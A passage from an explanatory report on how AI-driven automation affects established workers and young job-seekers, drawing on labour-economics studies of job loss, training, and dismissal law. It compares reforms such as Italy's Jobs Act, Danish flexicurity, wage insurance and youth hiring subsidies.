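This case also shows how time as an outsider can reduce a worker's protection later. The draughtsman had worked for the company for about 25 months from 2018, on training and temporary contracts. He then left, and the company rehired him seven and a half months later. The judge decided this gap was too long and counted his service only from 2021. At the rate used for the award, those 25 months would have added about 5,500 euros.

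In Italy, a graphic designer lost her case against the cybersecurity company that had dismissed her. Her manager had taken over much of her work using AI tools, but the Tribunale di Roma (2025) based its decision mainly on the company's financial crisis and the lack of another suitable post. In the title of the commentary *AI e legittimità del licenziamento* ("AI and the legitimacy of dismissal"), Di Modica (2026) calls the reaction to the ruling much ado about almost nothing. Presutto (2026), in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente* ("Dismissal and intelligent automation"), agrees that the judge applied settled law but considers it inadequate. Italian employers must look for another post before dismissing someone, and Presutto would also require them to retrain the worker.

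The existing Italian rule could hurt outsiders. To show that it had no other post for a dismissed worker, an employer can rely on evidence that all its jobs were filled and that it hired nobody for a reasonable period afterwards. This makes it harder to replace an experienced worker with a cheaper newcomer under a pretext. But it also gives an employer that really has automated a job a reason to delay hiring for other jobs.

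### Why politics may favour insiders

In *Insider-Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies* (2005), the political scientist David Rueda argues that social democratic parties rely on the votes of insiders, who want their jobs protected. In his account, outsiders would gain more from training, help with finding work and better unemployment benefits, but insiders pay taxes for these and seldom expect to need them. Using opinion surveys and data from 16 rich countries between 1973 and 1995, Rueda found that left-wing governments were associated with stronger employment protection, but not with more spending on training or benefits for the unemployed.

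Bruno Palier and Kathleen Thelen (2010), in *Institutionalizing Dualism*, describe how large French and German manufacturers responded to foreign competition from the late 1970s. Managers needed skilled workers' cooperation, and worker representatives wanted to save those workers' jobs. The two sides agreed on more flexible work and early retirement for the core workforce, while firms moved other tasks to outside suppliers. Governments later allowed more temporary and low-paid jobs, and added basic benefits for people poorly covered by the main social insurance system.

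The 1960 dock agreement follows much the same pattern, although the United States has little dismissal law. Employers needed the registered men's consent and bought it, but they didn't need the consent of casual workers. A company introducing AI today could similarly stop hiring juniors while promising its experienced staff that nobody will be dismissed.

Neither account requires insiders to wish outsiders harm. A union negotiates for its members, and people who have never been hired usually aren't members. These works describe political patterns and do not measure how many outsiders would have had jobs under different policies.

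### Do insiders and outsiders really want different things?

Insiders and outsiders often live together. A claims handler with fifteen years' service may have a daughter looking for her first job and a husband on a temporary contract. All three may suffer if the handler loses her job, but she also has good reason to care whether firms hire beginners. Silja Häusermann and colleagues (2016) found in *Sharing the Risk?* that insecure workers' views on social policy depend partly on whether their partner has a secure job. This weakens the political divide between insiders and outsiders, though it doesn't help people who live alone or whose whole family is insecure.

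Outsiders may also support employment protection because they hope to benefit from it later. In *Barriers to Entry* (2009), Patrick Emmenegger found little sign in survey data that outsiders opposed it more than insiders did. Outsiders may underestimate how much it harms them, or they may prefer waiting longer for a secure job to getting an insecure one easily.

Unions sometimes bargain for outsiders. Three Italian union federations set up branches for temporary workers in 1998. In 2012 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won pay supplements for agency workers and rules that helped them move into permanent jobs. *Straight to the Core* (Chiara Benassi and Lisa Dorigatti, 2015) attributes IG Metall's change of approach partly to the threat that cheap agency work posed to permanent staff. Self-interest can thus lead insiders to help outsiders. This motive may be weaker with AI, because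 software can also undercut permanent staff but unions cannot organise it.

Spain's 2021 reform only partly supports each side of the argument, because unions agreed to restrict temporary contracts but gave up none of the ordinary protection of permanent staff.

AI might bring the interests of insiders and outsiders closer by making insiders less secure. Rueda's later work suggests that insiders become more willing to support spending on the unemployed when they fear losing their own jobs. Lawyers, programmers and accountants who once felt safe might then favour better benefits and retraining for everyone. They might equally demand protection for their own jobs, as professional bodies already do for their members.

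Survey evidence gives more support to the second possibility. For *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Aina Gallego and colleagues surveyed workers in Spain. Those who worried about technology were more likely to want the government to slow technological change, but not clearly more likely to want compensation such as redistribution. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Baobao Zhang told American workers how automation threatened jobs. The information convinced them that the threat was real but didn't change their views on welfare policy.

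By contrast, Thewissen and Rueda (2019) found in *Automation and the Welfare State* that Europeans in jobs at greater risk of automation were more supportive of redistribution. They measured risk by how routine a job was, so most lawyers and programmers counted as fairly safe. The data in all three studies predate ChatGPT's release, so none of them shows how professionals react when software starts doing their own work.

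## Is it worse to lose a job or never to get one?

People who lose an established job usually lose more than people who start work in a bad year. But several young people can pass through one entry-level post in the time that one incumbent would hold a secure job, so protecting incumbents may still cause the larger total loss. Economists call a lasting loss of either kind scarring.

### What established workers lose

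In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss Across Countries*, Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2022) measured how much established workers in seven European countries lost when they lost a job. They studied people aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with an employer and then lost their job when the workplace shrank by 30 percent or more. They compared each person with a similar worker who had not lost a job this way. Most were insiders, with 86 to 94 percent on permanent contracts in the four countries that record contract type.

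| Country | Earnings after one year | Earnings after five years | Chance of having work after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | −18% | −12% | −4 points |
| Sweden | −20% | −11% | −4 points |
| France | −20% | −12% | −6 points |
| Austria | −39% | −22% | −9 points |
| Portugal | −35% | −24% | −17 points |
| Italy | −40% | −28% | −18 points |
| Spain | −46% | −33% | −16 points |

The losses are much larger in Southern Europe mainly because many people there never go back to work. Among those who lost their jobs in 2010, 15 percent in Spain, 20 percent in Italy and 24 percent in Portugal had not worked again within five years, compared with 3 percent in Sweden and 5 percent in France. Women were more likely than men never to return to work. The Spanish data start in 2007, so the country's long slump probably makes its measured losses larger than they would be in normal times.

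Strict dismissal law can't be the whole explanation, because France and Sweden also protect incumbents and their earnings losses after job loss are close to Denmark's. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, a summary by VATT, a Finnish research institute involved in the study, points to policies such as retraining and job-search help. Seven countries are too few to establish that these policies explain the difference.

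A dual labour market may still make job loss worse, because a dismissed insider often has to start again as an outsider. In Italy, dismissed workers' earnings losses grew from about 25 percent in the 1990s to 40 percent in the 2010s. Bertheau and colleagues link this increase to more of these workers ending up in lower-paid temporary jobs.

Workers with long service tend to lose more when they lose a job. A claims clerk who earns 40,000 euros but could earn only 34,000 elsewhere loses the difference on leaving. Bertheau and colleagues estimate that moving to worse-paying employers explains about a third of the fall in daily pay after job loss in Spain and all of it in Portugal. The clerk also loses any seniority rights and can no longer use knowledge that only the old employer needed.

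Age matters because an older worker has fewer years to retrain and often has a home and family that make moving hard. The European evidence is mixed, though. In Spain, Italy and Portugal, people who didn't return to work were about two years older than those who did, but in France and Denmark they were younger. The study also leaves out everyone over 50, to avoid confusing job loss with early retirement.

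American records cover a longer period. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up men's lost earnings over the twenty years after a mass layoff, discounting later losses by 5 percent a year. Men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. These men were also established workers, under 50 with at least three years in the job, according to NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*.

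### What a bad start costs

Nobody has yet followed young people shut out by AI for long enough to measure their losses, so the best available guide is research on people who start work in a recession. Von Wachter reviews this research in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (2020). For college graduates, a typical recession lowers annual earnings by about 10 percent at first, and the loss fades after about ten years. The evidence includes Lisa Kahn's study of Americans who graduated around the recession of the early 1980s, and a study of Canadian graduates by Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz. In deep recessions like those in the two studies, recovery can take up to 15 years.

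People with less education lose more. The table shows losses for Americans who start work when unemployment has risen by five percentage points, again with later losses discounted by 5 percent a year.

| Group | Share of first ten years' earnings lost | Loss in years of average pay |
|---|---|---|
| All new entrants | 9% | 0.75 |
| College graduates | 5% | 0.4 |
| Less educated entrants | 13% | 1.0 |

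Non-white entrants lose about 11 percent, mostly because they work fewer weeks in the first four years.

In the Canadian study, people who graduated in a recession started at smaller, lower-paying firms. For about five years they changed jobs more often than usual, moving to better employers, and then caught up gradually through pay rises from the employers they stayed with. Graduates whose college and subject predicted high earnings earned less only briefly, while those with the lowest predicted earnings could lose earnings permanently.

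If recovery depends on changing employers, it should be slower where protected workers stay in their jobs and few vacancies open. Japan is an extreme case, because most graduates there find a regular job through recruitment at the end of university, and those who miss out can't take part again. Kondo found that these graduates often spent years in unstable or part-time work.

Kahn found that the earnings gap widened again after about 15 years. Schwandt and von Wachter found that Americans who had started work in the recession of the early 1980s had higher death rates from their late thirties onwards, with more deaths from heart disease, liver disease and drug overdoses. New entrants also seldom qualify for unemployment insurance, as was the case for many young Spaniards in the pandemic.

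### Why the two figures don't measure the same thing

The 2.8 years of lost pay is an average for people who all lost a job, while the 0.75 years is an average for everyone who started work in a bad year, most of whom did find work. Someone who misses out on a job because of AI could lose considerably more than 0.75 years' pay, so the two figures don't show that losing a job is almost four times as bad as never getting one.

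A recession reduces hiring in most occupations at once but eventually ends, whereas AI might close off some occupations permanently and leave others open. A would-be claims handler who becomes an electrician may lose very little, but someone who trained for years to do work that no longer exists may lose more than someone who graduated into a recession.

The two figures are also hard to compare because a year's pay is more euros for a 45-year-old than for a 22-year-old, and the figure for established workers covers twenty years rather than ten. Von Wachter mentions German research that offers a closer comparison. Apprentices whose firm did not keep them on after training earned substantially less at first, but the loss faded after about five years. This suggests that young people recover from losing a particular job faster than established workers do.

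### Twenty clerks or twenty missing vacancies

With those cautions, one can make a rough comparison for the firm with twenty surplus clerks, each paid 40,000 euros a year. It can dismiss them, or it can freeze hiring until twenty people have left. The total loss to workers is

total loss = number of people affected × loss per person

Suppose dismissed clerks lose as much as the men in Davis and von Wachter's study, and young people who miss out on a job lose three-quarters of a year's pay, the average for a bad year. If entrants earn an average of 30,000 euros a year, each young person who misses out loses 22,500 euros.

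| What the firm does | People affected | Loss per person (€) | Total loss (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses 20 clerks, low unemployment | 20 | 56,000 | 1.12 |
| Dismisses 20 clerks, high unemployment | 20 | 112,000 | 2.24 |
| Freezes hiring, one entrant misses each post | 20 | 22,500 | 0.45 |
| Freezes hiring, three entrants miss each post | 60 | 22,500 | 1.35 |
| Freezes hiring, five entrants miss each post | 100 | 22,500 | 2.25 |

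More than one entrant can miss the same post because people often leave entry-level jobs quickly. If each person stays two years, a post that disappears would have employed five people over ten years. When unemployment is high, the freeze becomes the worse choice once about five entrants miss each post. The estimate of entrants' losses comes from a severe downturn, so it probably overstates what they lose when jobs are plentiful.

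The threshold depends heavily on who misses out. It falls from five entrants per post to 3.7 if they have little education and lose a full year's pay, and rises to 9.3 if they are graduates who lose 40% of a year's pay. If people who actually miss a job lose twice the average for their cohort, the original threshold falls to 2.5. It would be 3.3 if a euro mattered one and a half times as much to an entrant as to a clerk because entrants earn less.

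Two omissions affect the comparison in the other direction. Some dismissed clerks take vacancies that young people would otherwise have filled, so dismissals also hurt entrants. Also, someone who misses out on a job they would have kept for only two years may lose less than the table assumes.

A hiring freeze probably does less harm than dismissals in an office like this one, where only 5% of clerks leave each year and a new hire could expect to stay a long time. The case for a freeze is much weaker in call centres and other workplaces where thousands of young people get their first job and soon move on. Severance of half a year's pay would also weaken the case, because it would cover 20,000 euros of each dismissed clerk's loss.

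### When telephone exchanges became automatic

In the best historical study of both groups, which covers American telephone operators, the incumbents did worse. In 1920, connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young women in the United States. Over the next twenty years, AT&T replaced most local operators with mechanical switches, one city at a time. Because cities switched at different times, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare those that had switched with those that had not.

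The number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched to mechanical dialing. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of young women's employment at any one time. But turnover was so high that Feigenbaum and Gross think the change may have closed off an entry-level job for 10 to 15 percent of the most affected cohorts, or at least five people for each post.

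Because women changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross tracked those already working as operators by matching census records to family trees that users had compiled on a genealogy website. They then compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in other cities. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Those still working were in occupations whose typical pay was about 5 percent lower. These losses would probably have been larger if fewer women in that period had left paid work anyway.

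Later cohorts of young women were about as likely to have jobs as before, though the estimates can't rule out a small fall in employment. More of them became waitresses, typists and secretaries. On average, typical pay in the occupations young women entered was about 1 percent lower than before, and about 2 percent lower for those aged 16 to 20.

If AT&T had been forced to keep its existing operators, young women might not have been harmed much, because other employers wanted them. Protecting incumbents harms outsiders least when the number of other jobs is growing. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women fared worse in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when fewer other jobs were available.

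The result may not apply to AI, mainly because generative AI can do much of the office work that young people turned to when telephone switching was automated, and again when robots reached German factories. Mechanical switches couldn't type letters, so typing remained a good alternative.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

The harm from a hiring freeze is also not limited to today's incumbents or today's applicants. A profession that stops training beginners will eventually run short of experienced workers. According to Mehta (2026), in *Europe’s youth job crisis risks creating a talent-pipeline problem*, about 80 percent of EU employers already report difficulty finding people with the right skills, even as many cut entry-level hiring. The German drug company Bayer still runs its graduate and apprenticeship schemes, but on a smaller scale.

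Firms have long had a reason to train too few people. If a law firm teaches a graduate skills that other law firms want, a rival can hire the graduate away. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, named after the economist Gary Becker, explains that firms deal with this by having juniors do useful work while they learn. A firm that can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at 400 to 600 dollars an hour recovers the cost of training before the lawyer leaves. AI threatens this arrangement if clients stop paying for contract review.

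Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. AI reduces what a firm earns from a beginner, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes training more valuable. Kellogg Insight (2026) quotes Rayo describing a "race between the two". The outcome depends on a ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained worker using AI ÷ output of AI alone

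If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI can make it collapse.

A simplified example shows why e appears. A trainee has no money to pay for lessons, so the firm keeps everything the trainee produces. It teaches just fast enough that the trainee never gains by leaving early. If both discount future money at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year, the trainee's output must grow at that rate, and the firm's gain from T years of training is

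gain = T × G × e^(−0.2T)

where G is a trained worker's yearly output. Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. The gain is greatest at five years, with the trainee starting at G/e, or 37 percent of a trained worker's output. But no one will pay for work that AI can do alone. If AI is already above 37 percent, the firm has to bring the trainee up to AI's level at once and has less left to teach in exchange for work.

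| AI alone (€ a year) | Trained worker with AI (€ a year) | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's gain (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 120,000 | 4 | 5 years | 221,000 |
| 60,000 | 120,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | 208,000 |
| 100,000 | 120,000 | 1.2 | 11 months | 91,000 |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 | 5 years | 552,000 |

In the third case, the firm stops taking trainees if teaching someone costs it 100,000 euros. In the fourth, AI is just as good at beginners' work, but training pays better than ever because experts gain so much from AI.

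Training can also get worse even when the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers skills that are hard to write down and that people learn only by working beside an expert. In this model, the economy grows because the best experts each teach several beginners, which spreads the best methods. Suppose the best insurer in a city automates its entry-level work and cuts its trainees from ten to two, and the other eight train at weaker firms. Output rises at first and everyone has a job, but fewer people learn from the best. Ide shows that this can reduce growth and welfare. The kind of employment records researchers use to study AI's effect on young people would not show this decline in training.

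Technology could also have the opposite effect. If it let the best experts teach more beginners at once, growth would rise in Ide's model.

### Will AI speed up learning?

Beginners might become experts sooner if AI helps them learn. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI helped less experienced workers most and let them catch up faster. It also cites an education experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to AI did better while they had it, but worse in exams once they lost it. The effect on learning may therefore depend on whether AI explains the work or does it for them.

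Faster learning would ease a future shortage of experts, but it wouldn't bring back entry-level jobs. In Friebel and colleagues' model, a stable workforce has to promote as many juniors as it loses seniors, which gives

juniors per senior = share of seniors leaving ÷ (share of juniors staying × share of juniors who qualify)

Suppose that each year 10 percent of seniors leave, 80 percent of juniors stay, and 5 percent of those who stay learn enough for promotion. The workforce then needs 2.5 juniors per senior to replace the seniors who leave. If AI triples the speed of learning, so that 15 percent qualify each year, it needs only 0.83. The workforce changes permanently from the usual pyramid, with many juniors at the bottom, to a diamond, with more people in the middle.

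If AI makes people more productive but doesn't help them learn faster, the old ratio eventually returns, but the transition can be rough. Firms first have more seniors than they need, so they freeze junior hiring. Later they run short of seniors and hire juniors in large numbers. With the original figures, an employer that had 100 seniors and cut its juniors from 250 to 125 would have only about 80 seniors after five years. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter during the freeze a "lost cohort". Those who enter a few years later find more openings than usual.

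In the model, dismissing people costs nothing. Employment protection would probably prolong the freeze but also slow the fall in the number of experts.

Firms may also redesign entry-level jobs instead of abolishing them. A junior claims handler could spend less time writing letters and more time checking AI decisions and talking to customers. Friebel and colleagues cite research by Humlum and Vestergaard in which Danish firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks and did not cut staff. Longer-lasting contracts might encourage firms to redesign jobs, since Spanish employers advertised more training after the government restricted temporary work.

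The incentive to train is greatest for firms that depend on knowledge they can't hire from outside. If an experienced outsider would need years to learn a firm's systems and customers, the firm has to train its own experts or do without them. A firm whose work is similar to its competitors' can cut its trainees and hope to recruit people trained elsewhere later, but this stops working if enough competitors do the same.

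## Which reforms would spread the burden more evenly?

A good reform would reduce what outsiders lose to AI without simply passing the loss on to insiders. Of the five reforms below, wage insurance for older workers and subsidies for employing young people have the best evidence of raising employment, but each helps only one age group. The evidence for changing dismissal rules is weaker, partly because Italy, which made the clearest attempt, introduced a large hiring subsidy at almost the same time.

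### A contract whose protection grows with time

Under a single contract, every job is open-ended from the first day, and the cost of dismissing a worker rises gradually with time in the job. Employers then have less reason to dismiss workers just before they would become permanent, as firms do in Blanchard and Landier's model.

Italy's Jobs Act introduced such a contract for new open-ended hires from March 2015, but kept fixed-term contracts alongside it. Until then, a firm with more than 15 employees might have to reinstate a worker it had dismissed unfairly, and the cost could reach 36 months' pay even for a recent hire. The new contract replaced reinstatement with fixed compensation in most economic dismissals. The table shows the original amounts in months of pay.

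| Years in the job | Court finds the dismissal unfair | Worker accepts an out-of-court payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 |
| 18 | 24 | 18 |

The single contract makes it less risky to hire or promote an outsider, but it keeps the incentive to dismiss the newest staff first.

Two months before the new contract, the government also began exempting employers from social security contributions for new open-ended hires. The exemption was worth up to 8,060 euros a year for three years. Boeri and Garibaldi (2019), in *A Tale of Comprehensive Labor Market Reforms*, separate the two measures with a simple model of a firm's decisions:

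hire if value of the job + subsidy ≥ 0

dismiss if value of keeping the worker < −dismissal cost

A subsidy raises hiring. Lower dismissal costs also raise hiring, because a firm risks less by taking someone on, but they raise dismissals too. Only firms with more than 15 employees got lower dismissal costs, so Boeri and Garibaldi compared firms on either side of that threshold, using monthly records of firms that had 10 to 20 employees at some point in 2013 or 2014.

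Open-ended hiring rose by almost 30 percent in early 2015, reached nearly six times its usual level in December, just before the government cut the subsidy, and returned to roughly its old level in 2016. More temporary workers became permanent, while fixed-term hiring hardly changed. Dismissals rose only in the larger firms and stayed higher after the subsidy shrank, as one would expect if the new contract caused the increase. Boeri and Garibaldi call the rise in dismissals much smaller than the effect on hiring, but Pigini and Staffolani (2022) cite their work as finding about 50 percent more dismissals than in the control group.

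The subsidy probably increased hiring more than the new contract did. Sestito and Viviano's study of the Veneto region, as summarised by Boeri and Garibaldi, attributed about 40 percent of new permanent hires to the subsidy and about 5 percent to the contract, but it covered only the contract's first few months. The contract may have had a lasting effect on firms' growth, since twice as many firms were growing past 15 employees at the end of 2016 as in 2014.

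Existing permanent staff in larger firms kept their old protection, so the reform did not move the loss onto them. But it created a new divide based on hiring date. Pigini and Staffolani point out that people with the old contract would lose it by changing jobs, which may discourage them from moving, as Sweden's seniority rule may.

Italy's Constitutional Court has since undone much of the design. Guerra (2024), in *Licenziamento e Corte Costituzionale (2018-2024)* ("Dismissal and the Constitutional Court"), lists 11 rulings on dismissal in six years. In 2018 the court ruled it unconstitutional to base compensation only on length of service, because the payments were neither adequate for unfairly dismissed workers nor a deterrent to employers. Judges still start from length of service but can also consider factors like the firm's size and both sides' conduct. This helps recent hires who are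 dismissed unfairly but makes the cost of hiring them less predictable, and predictability was much of the contract's appeal to employers.

In 2024 Italy's Constitutional Court restored reinstatement for some economic dismissals, Falasca reported in Il Sole 24 Ore. In July 2025 it struck down the six-month limit on compensation in small firms (Corte costituzionale, *Licenziamenti illegittimi nelle piccole imprese*, 2025). The maximum is now 18 months (*Piccole imprese, grandi problemi*, 2025). Six weeks before that ruling, Italians had voted in a referendum on abolishing the Jobs Act contract and the same limit. Only 30.6 percent of voters in Italy took part, too few for the result to count, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports. Shelton notes in *Italy* (2025) that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had encouraged people not to vote.

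A single contract might also fail if firms that automate keep using temporary contracts. *The complementarity between automation and flexible labour contracts* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2025) found, in a panel of about 10,450 Italian firms, that those investing in automation employed more people on flexible contracts, both in number and as a share of staff. Governments that want a single contract would therefore probably have to restrict temporary ones too, as Spain did in 2021. Traverso and colleagues warn that less flexibility would reduce the returns on automation.

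### Severance that workers take with them

Austria separated severance pay from dismissal for jobs that began in 2003 or later. Under the old system, an employer owed severance to a dismissed worker with at least three years' service, and a worker who resigned lost it. Under the new system, the employer contributes 1.53 percent of the worker's pay to an account from the second month of the job. A dismissed worker can withdraw the money after three years of contributions or leave it invested, and a worker who resigns keeps the account. The table compares the two systems in months of pay, before investment returns and charges.

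| Years with the employer | Old severance on dismissal | Paid into the account |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 9 | 3.7 |

The reform helps people who change jobs often, because short jobs now count towards their savings. It could also free up vacancies, since established workers no longer lose their severance by leaving. Kettemann, Kramarz and Zweimüller (2017) found in *Job Mobility and Creative Destruction* that the reform increased job mobility, but this doesn't show whether young people filled the vacancies.

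A severance account works more like savings than insurance. A worker who loses a job to AI after 20 years has no more in the account than a colleague with the same pay who was never dismissed, and much less than the old law would have provided. A beginner who can't get hired has nothing in it. And because the employer has already paid by the time it considers a dismissal, severance no longer discourages it from replacing people with software.

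### Easy dismissal with generous support

Denmark combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and retraining, a model known as flexicurity. Benefits replace up to 90 percent of previous pay for up to two years, although a cap means average earners get considerably less. Membership of the insurance funds is voluntary. People who have just completed a course of at least 18 months can also claim a lower benefit for a shorter time, even if they have never had a job. This matters for AI because most unemployment insurance excludes people who have not yet worked.

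Since French and Swedish workers recover from job loss about as well as Danish ones, the support may matter more than the easy dismissal.

A Danish experiment tested one part of the system by requiring newly unemployed people to attend an early job-search course and frequent meetings. *How to Help Unemployed Find Jobs Quickly* (Graversen and van Ours, 2008) found that half of the participants had left unemployment within 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the control group. But *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier et al., 2018) found that other unemployed people in the same regions then took longer to find work. The paper's model predicts that extending the programme to everyone would reduce overall welfare.

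So part of the participants' gain was a loss to other jobseekers. If Denmark helped dismissed claims handlers in the same way, they might take jobs that beginners would otherwise have got. Support helps both groups most when it moves people into jobs that employers are struggling to fill.

It is also expensive. Denmark has typically spent between 1.5 and 2 percent of GDP on job-search help, training and subsidised work, in addition to unemployment benefits. The United States spends about 0.1 percent. An extra 1 percent of GDP would cost Italy more than 20 billion euros a year.

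### Insurance against lower pay

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job that pays less than the old one. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition, which stopped taking new applicants in 2022. The formula, before limits, was

total income = new pay + 0.5 × (old pay − new pay)

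A worker whose annual pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year for up to two years. Payments were capped at $10,000 in total, and workers who earned more than $50,000 in their new job received nothing.

The subsidy makes a lower-paid job more attractive and gives people a reason to search harder. To measure the effect, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Because other rules, including those for disability insurance, also change at 50, the paper subtracts the difference between the same age groups at workplaces where the government had rejected a petition for trade assistance.

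Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared after four years. They earned over 18,000 dollars more in those four years, not counting the subsidy, mainly because they found work sooner. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of 68,630 dollars over the same period. The programme more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

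These results come from a small programme. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, so they hardly affected other jobseekers' chances of finding work. Hyman and colleagues warn that this could change if the government covered many more people. Results also depend on a programme's rules. A Canadian trial that paid 75 percent of the difference had only modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. A German programme required workers to apply before starting their new job, and few took part.

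Wage insurance reduces insiders' losses but doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure. It could even hurt beginners' chances of finding work if it leads older workers to accept entry-level jobs.

To get trade adjustment assistance, workers also had to show that trade had caused their layoffs. Investigators had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and they approved only about 61 percent of petitions over the programme's life. The programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Proving that AI caused a particular job loss would be at least as hard, especially if the employer had just stopped replacing people who left. It would be simpler to cover job losses from any cause, as the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI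 policy playbook* proposes for the safety net in general.

### Paying employers to take on beginners

Sweden subsidized youth employment from 2007 until the mid-2010s by cutting the payroll tax that employers pay for young workers. At its lowest, the rate was about half the normal one of over 30 percent. In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019), Saez, Schoefer and Seim found that youth employment rose by 2 to 3 percentage points. Firms with many young employees expanded and raised pay for older staff as well, which suggests that they weren't replacing older workers with young ones. Their competitors may still have lost business.

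The subsidy was expensive because it also covered young people who would have had jobs anyway. Egebark and Kaunitz estimated in *Do Payroll Tax Cuts Raise Youth Employment?* (2013) that each extra job cost more than four times as much as employing someone directly at the average wage. They found a smaller effect on employment than Saez and colleagues did. Subsidising only new hires is cheaper, but it gives firms a reason to replace existing staff. Boeri and Garibaldi found that dismissals in Italy jumped at the end of 2014, apparently because employers were making room for subsidised hires in 2015.

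A subsidy like Italy's wouldn't save a job that AI can do alone at much lower cost. In the office with twenty surplus clerks, AI costs 15,000 euros a year per post. Even a beginner on 30,000 euros would cost twice as much, and a subsidy of 8,060 euros would cover only about half the difference.

Subsidies could do more where firms hire beginners mainly for the skilled workers they will become. In the earlier training example, a firm gained 91,000 euros from a trainee and would stop taking trainees if teaching one cost 100,000 euros. Three years of the Italian subsidy, worth up to 24,180 euros, would make training worthwhile again. This suggests paying employers for completed training rather than for hiring, so that a firm can't collect the money and then let the trainee go.

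Governments can also require firms to train people. In France, companies with at least 250 employees pay an extra levy if apprentices and similar trainees make up less than 5 percent of their staff. This makes it more expensive for firms to respond to AI by cutting trainees. But firms can pay the levy instead, or reach 5 percent by replacing ordinary junior jobs with apprenticeships.

### Proposals made for AI

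In 2026, American politicians and researchers have made many proposals to address job losses from AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) calls them "a soup, not a plan". Most would help people who lose a job, and few are designed for people who never get one.

In October, Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Benefits could last 52 weeks instead of the usual maximum of 26 if unemployment reached 8.5 percent. A hiring freeze limited to young people in a few occupations would probably never raise unemployment that high. The extension therefore suits a general slump better than the narrower losses seen so far.

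A House bill would tax AI tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to fund jobs. The tax would start at 2 to 3 percent and rise with unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). In February, Senator Brian Schatz was planning a tax on AI companies' revenue. It would fund retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits, and pay for state and local governments to employ displaced workers (Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026)).

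The think tank Third Way proposes wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers. The economist Robert Litan, who has argued for wage insurance since the 1980s, sets out a plan for "transition insurance" in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which could also put them in contact with people outside unionised workplaces.

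| Proposal | Closest thing that governments have tried | Does it reach people who never got a job? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, broader unemployment benefits | Extended benefits in past recessions | Only if the new rules cover first-time job seekers |
| Wage insurance | The American programme for workers over 50 | No |
| Benefits run by unions | Danish and Swedish insurance funds | In Denmark, yes, for recent graduates |
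| Public jobs for displaced workers | Job programmes in past slumps | Only if they count as displaced |
| Tax on AI tokens or revenue | Nothing close | Depends on how the government spends it |

Solon and Gramm doubt that more support would help, arguing that past programmes did little for people changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else. Trade Adjustment Assistance partly supports their view, since it failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help. But its wage insurance helped those it covered and saved the government money.

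None of these proposals would open up work that a professional licence reserves for others. That would require changes to licensing rules.

### Should protection for older workers come down first?

Weaker dismissal rules would be especially dangerous for older workers if AI spreads quickly, because many who lose their jobs might not find comparable ones. Hyman and colleagues found that workers just too young for wage insurance earned an average of only about 17,000 dollars a year in the four years after losing their jobs, counting time out of work. Eligibility raised that by about 4,500 dollars a year. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who never find another job, even though they lose the most.

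Cutting job protection to create openings for the young would therefore fail the test if it left 55-year-olds permanently out of work. It also wouldn't guarantee those openings, because an employer that replaces a claims handler with software doesn't need to hire another one.

Supporters of reform can reply that insurance protects people wherever they work, while dismissal law protects only those with the right contract. But the insurance has to be in place before dismissals rise. The contribution it needs is roughly

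contribution as a share of pay = share of workers displaced each year × average payout in years of pay

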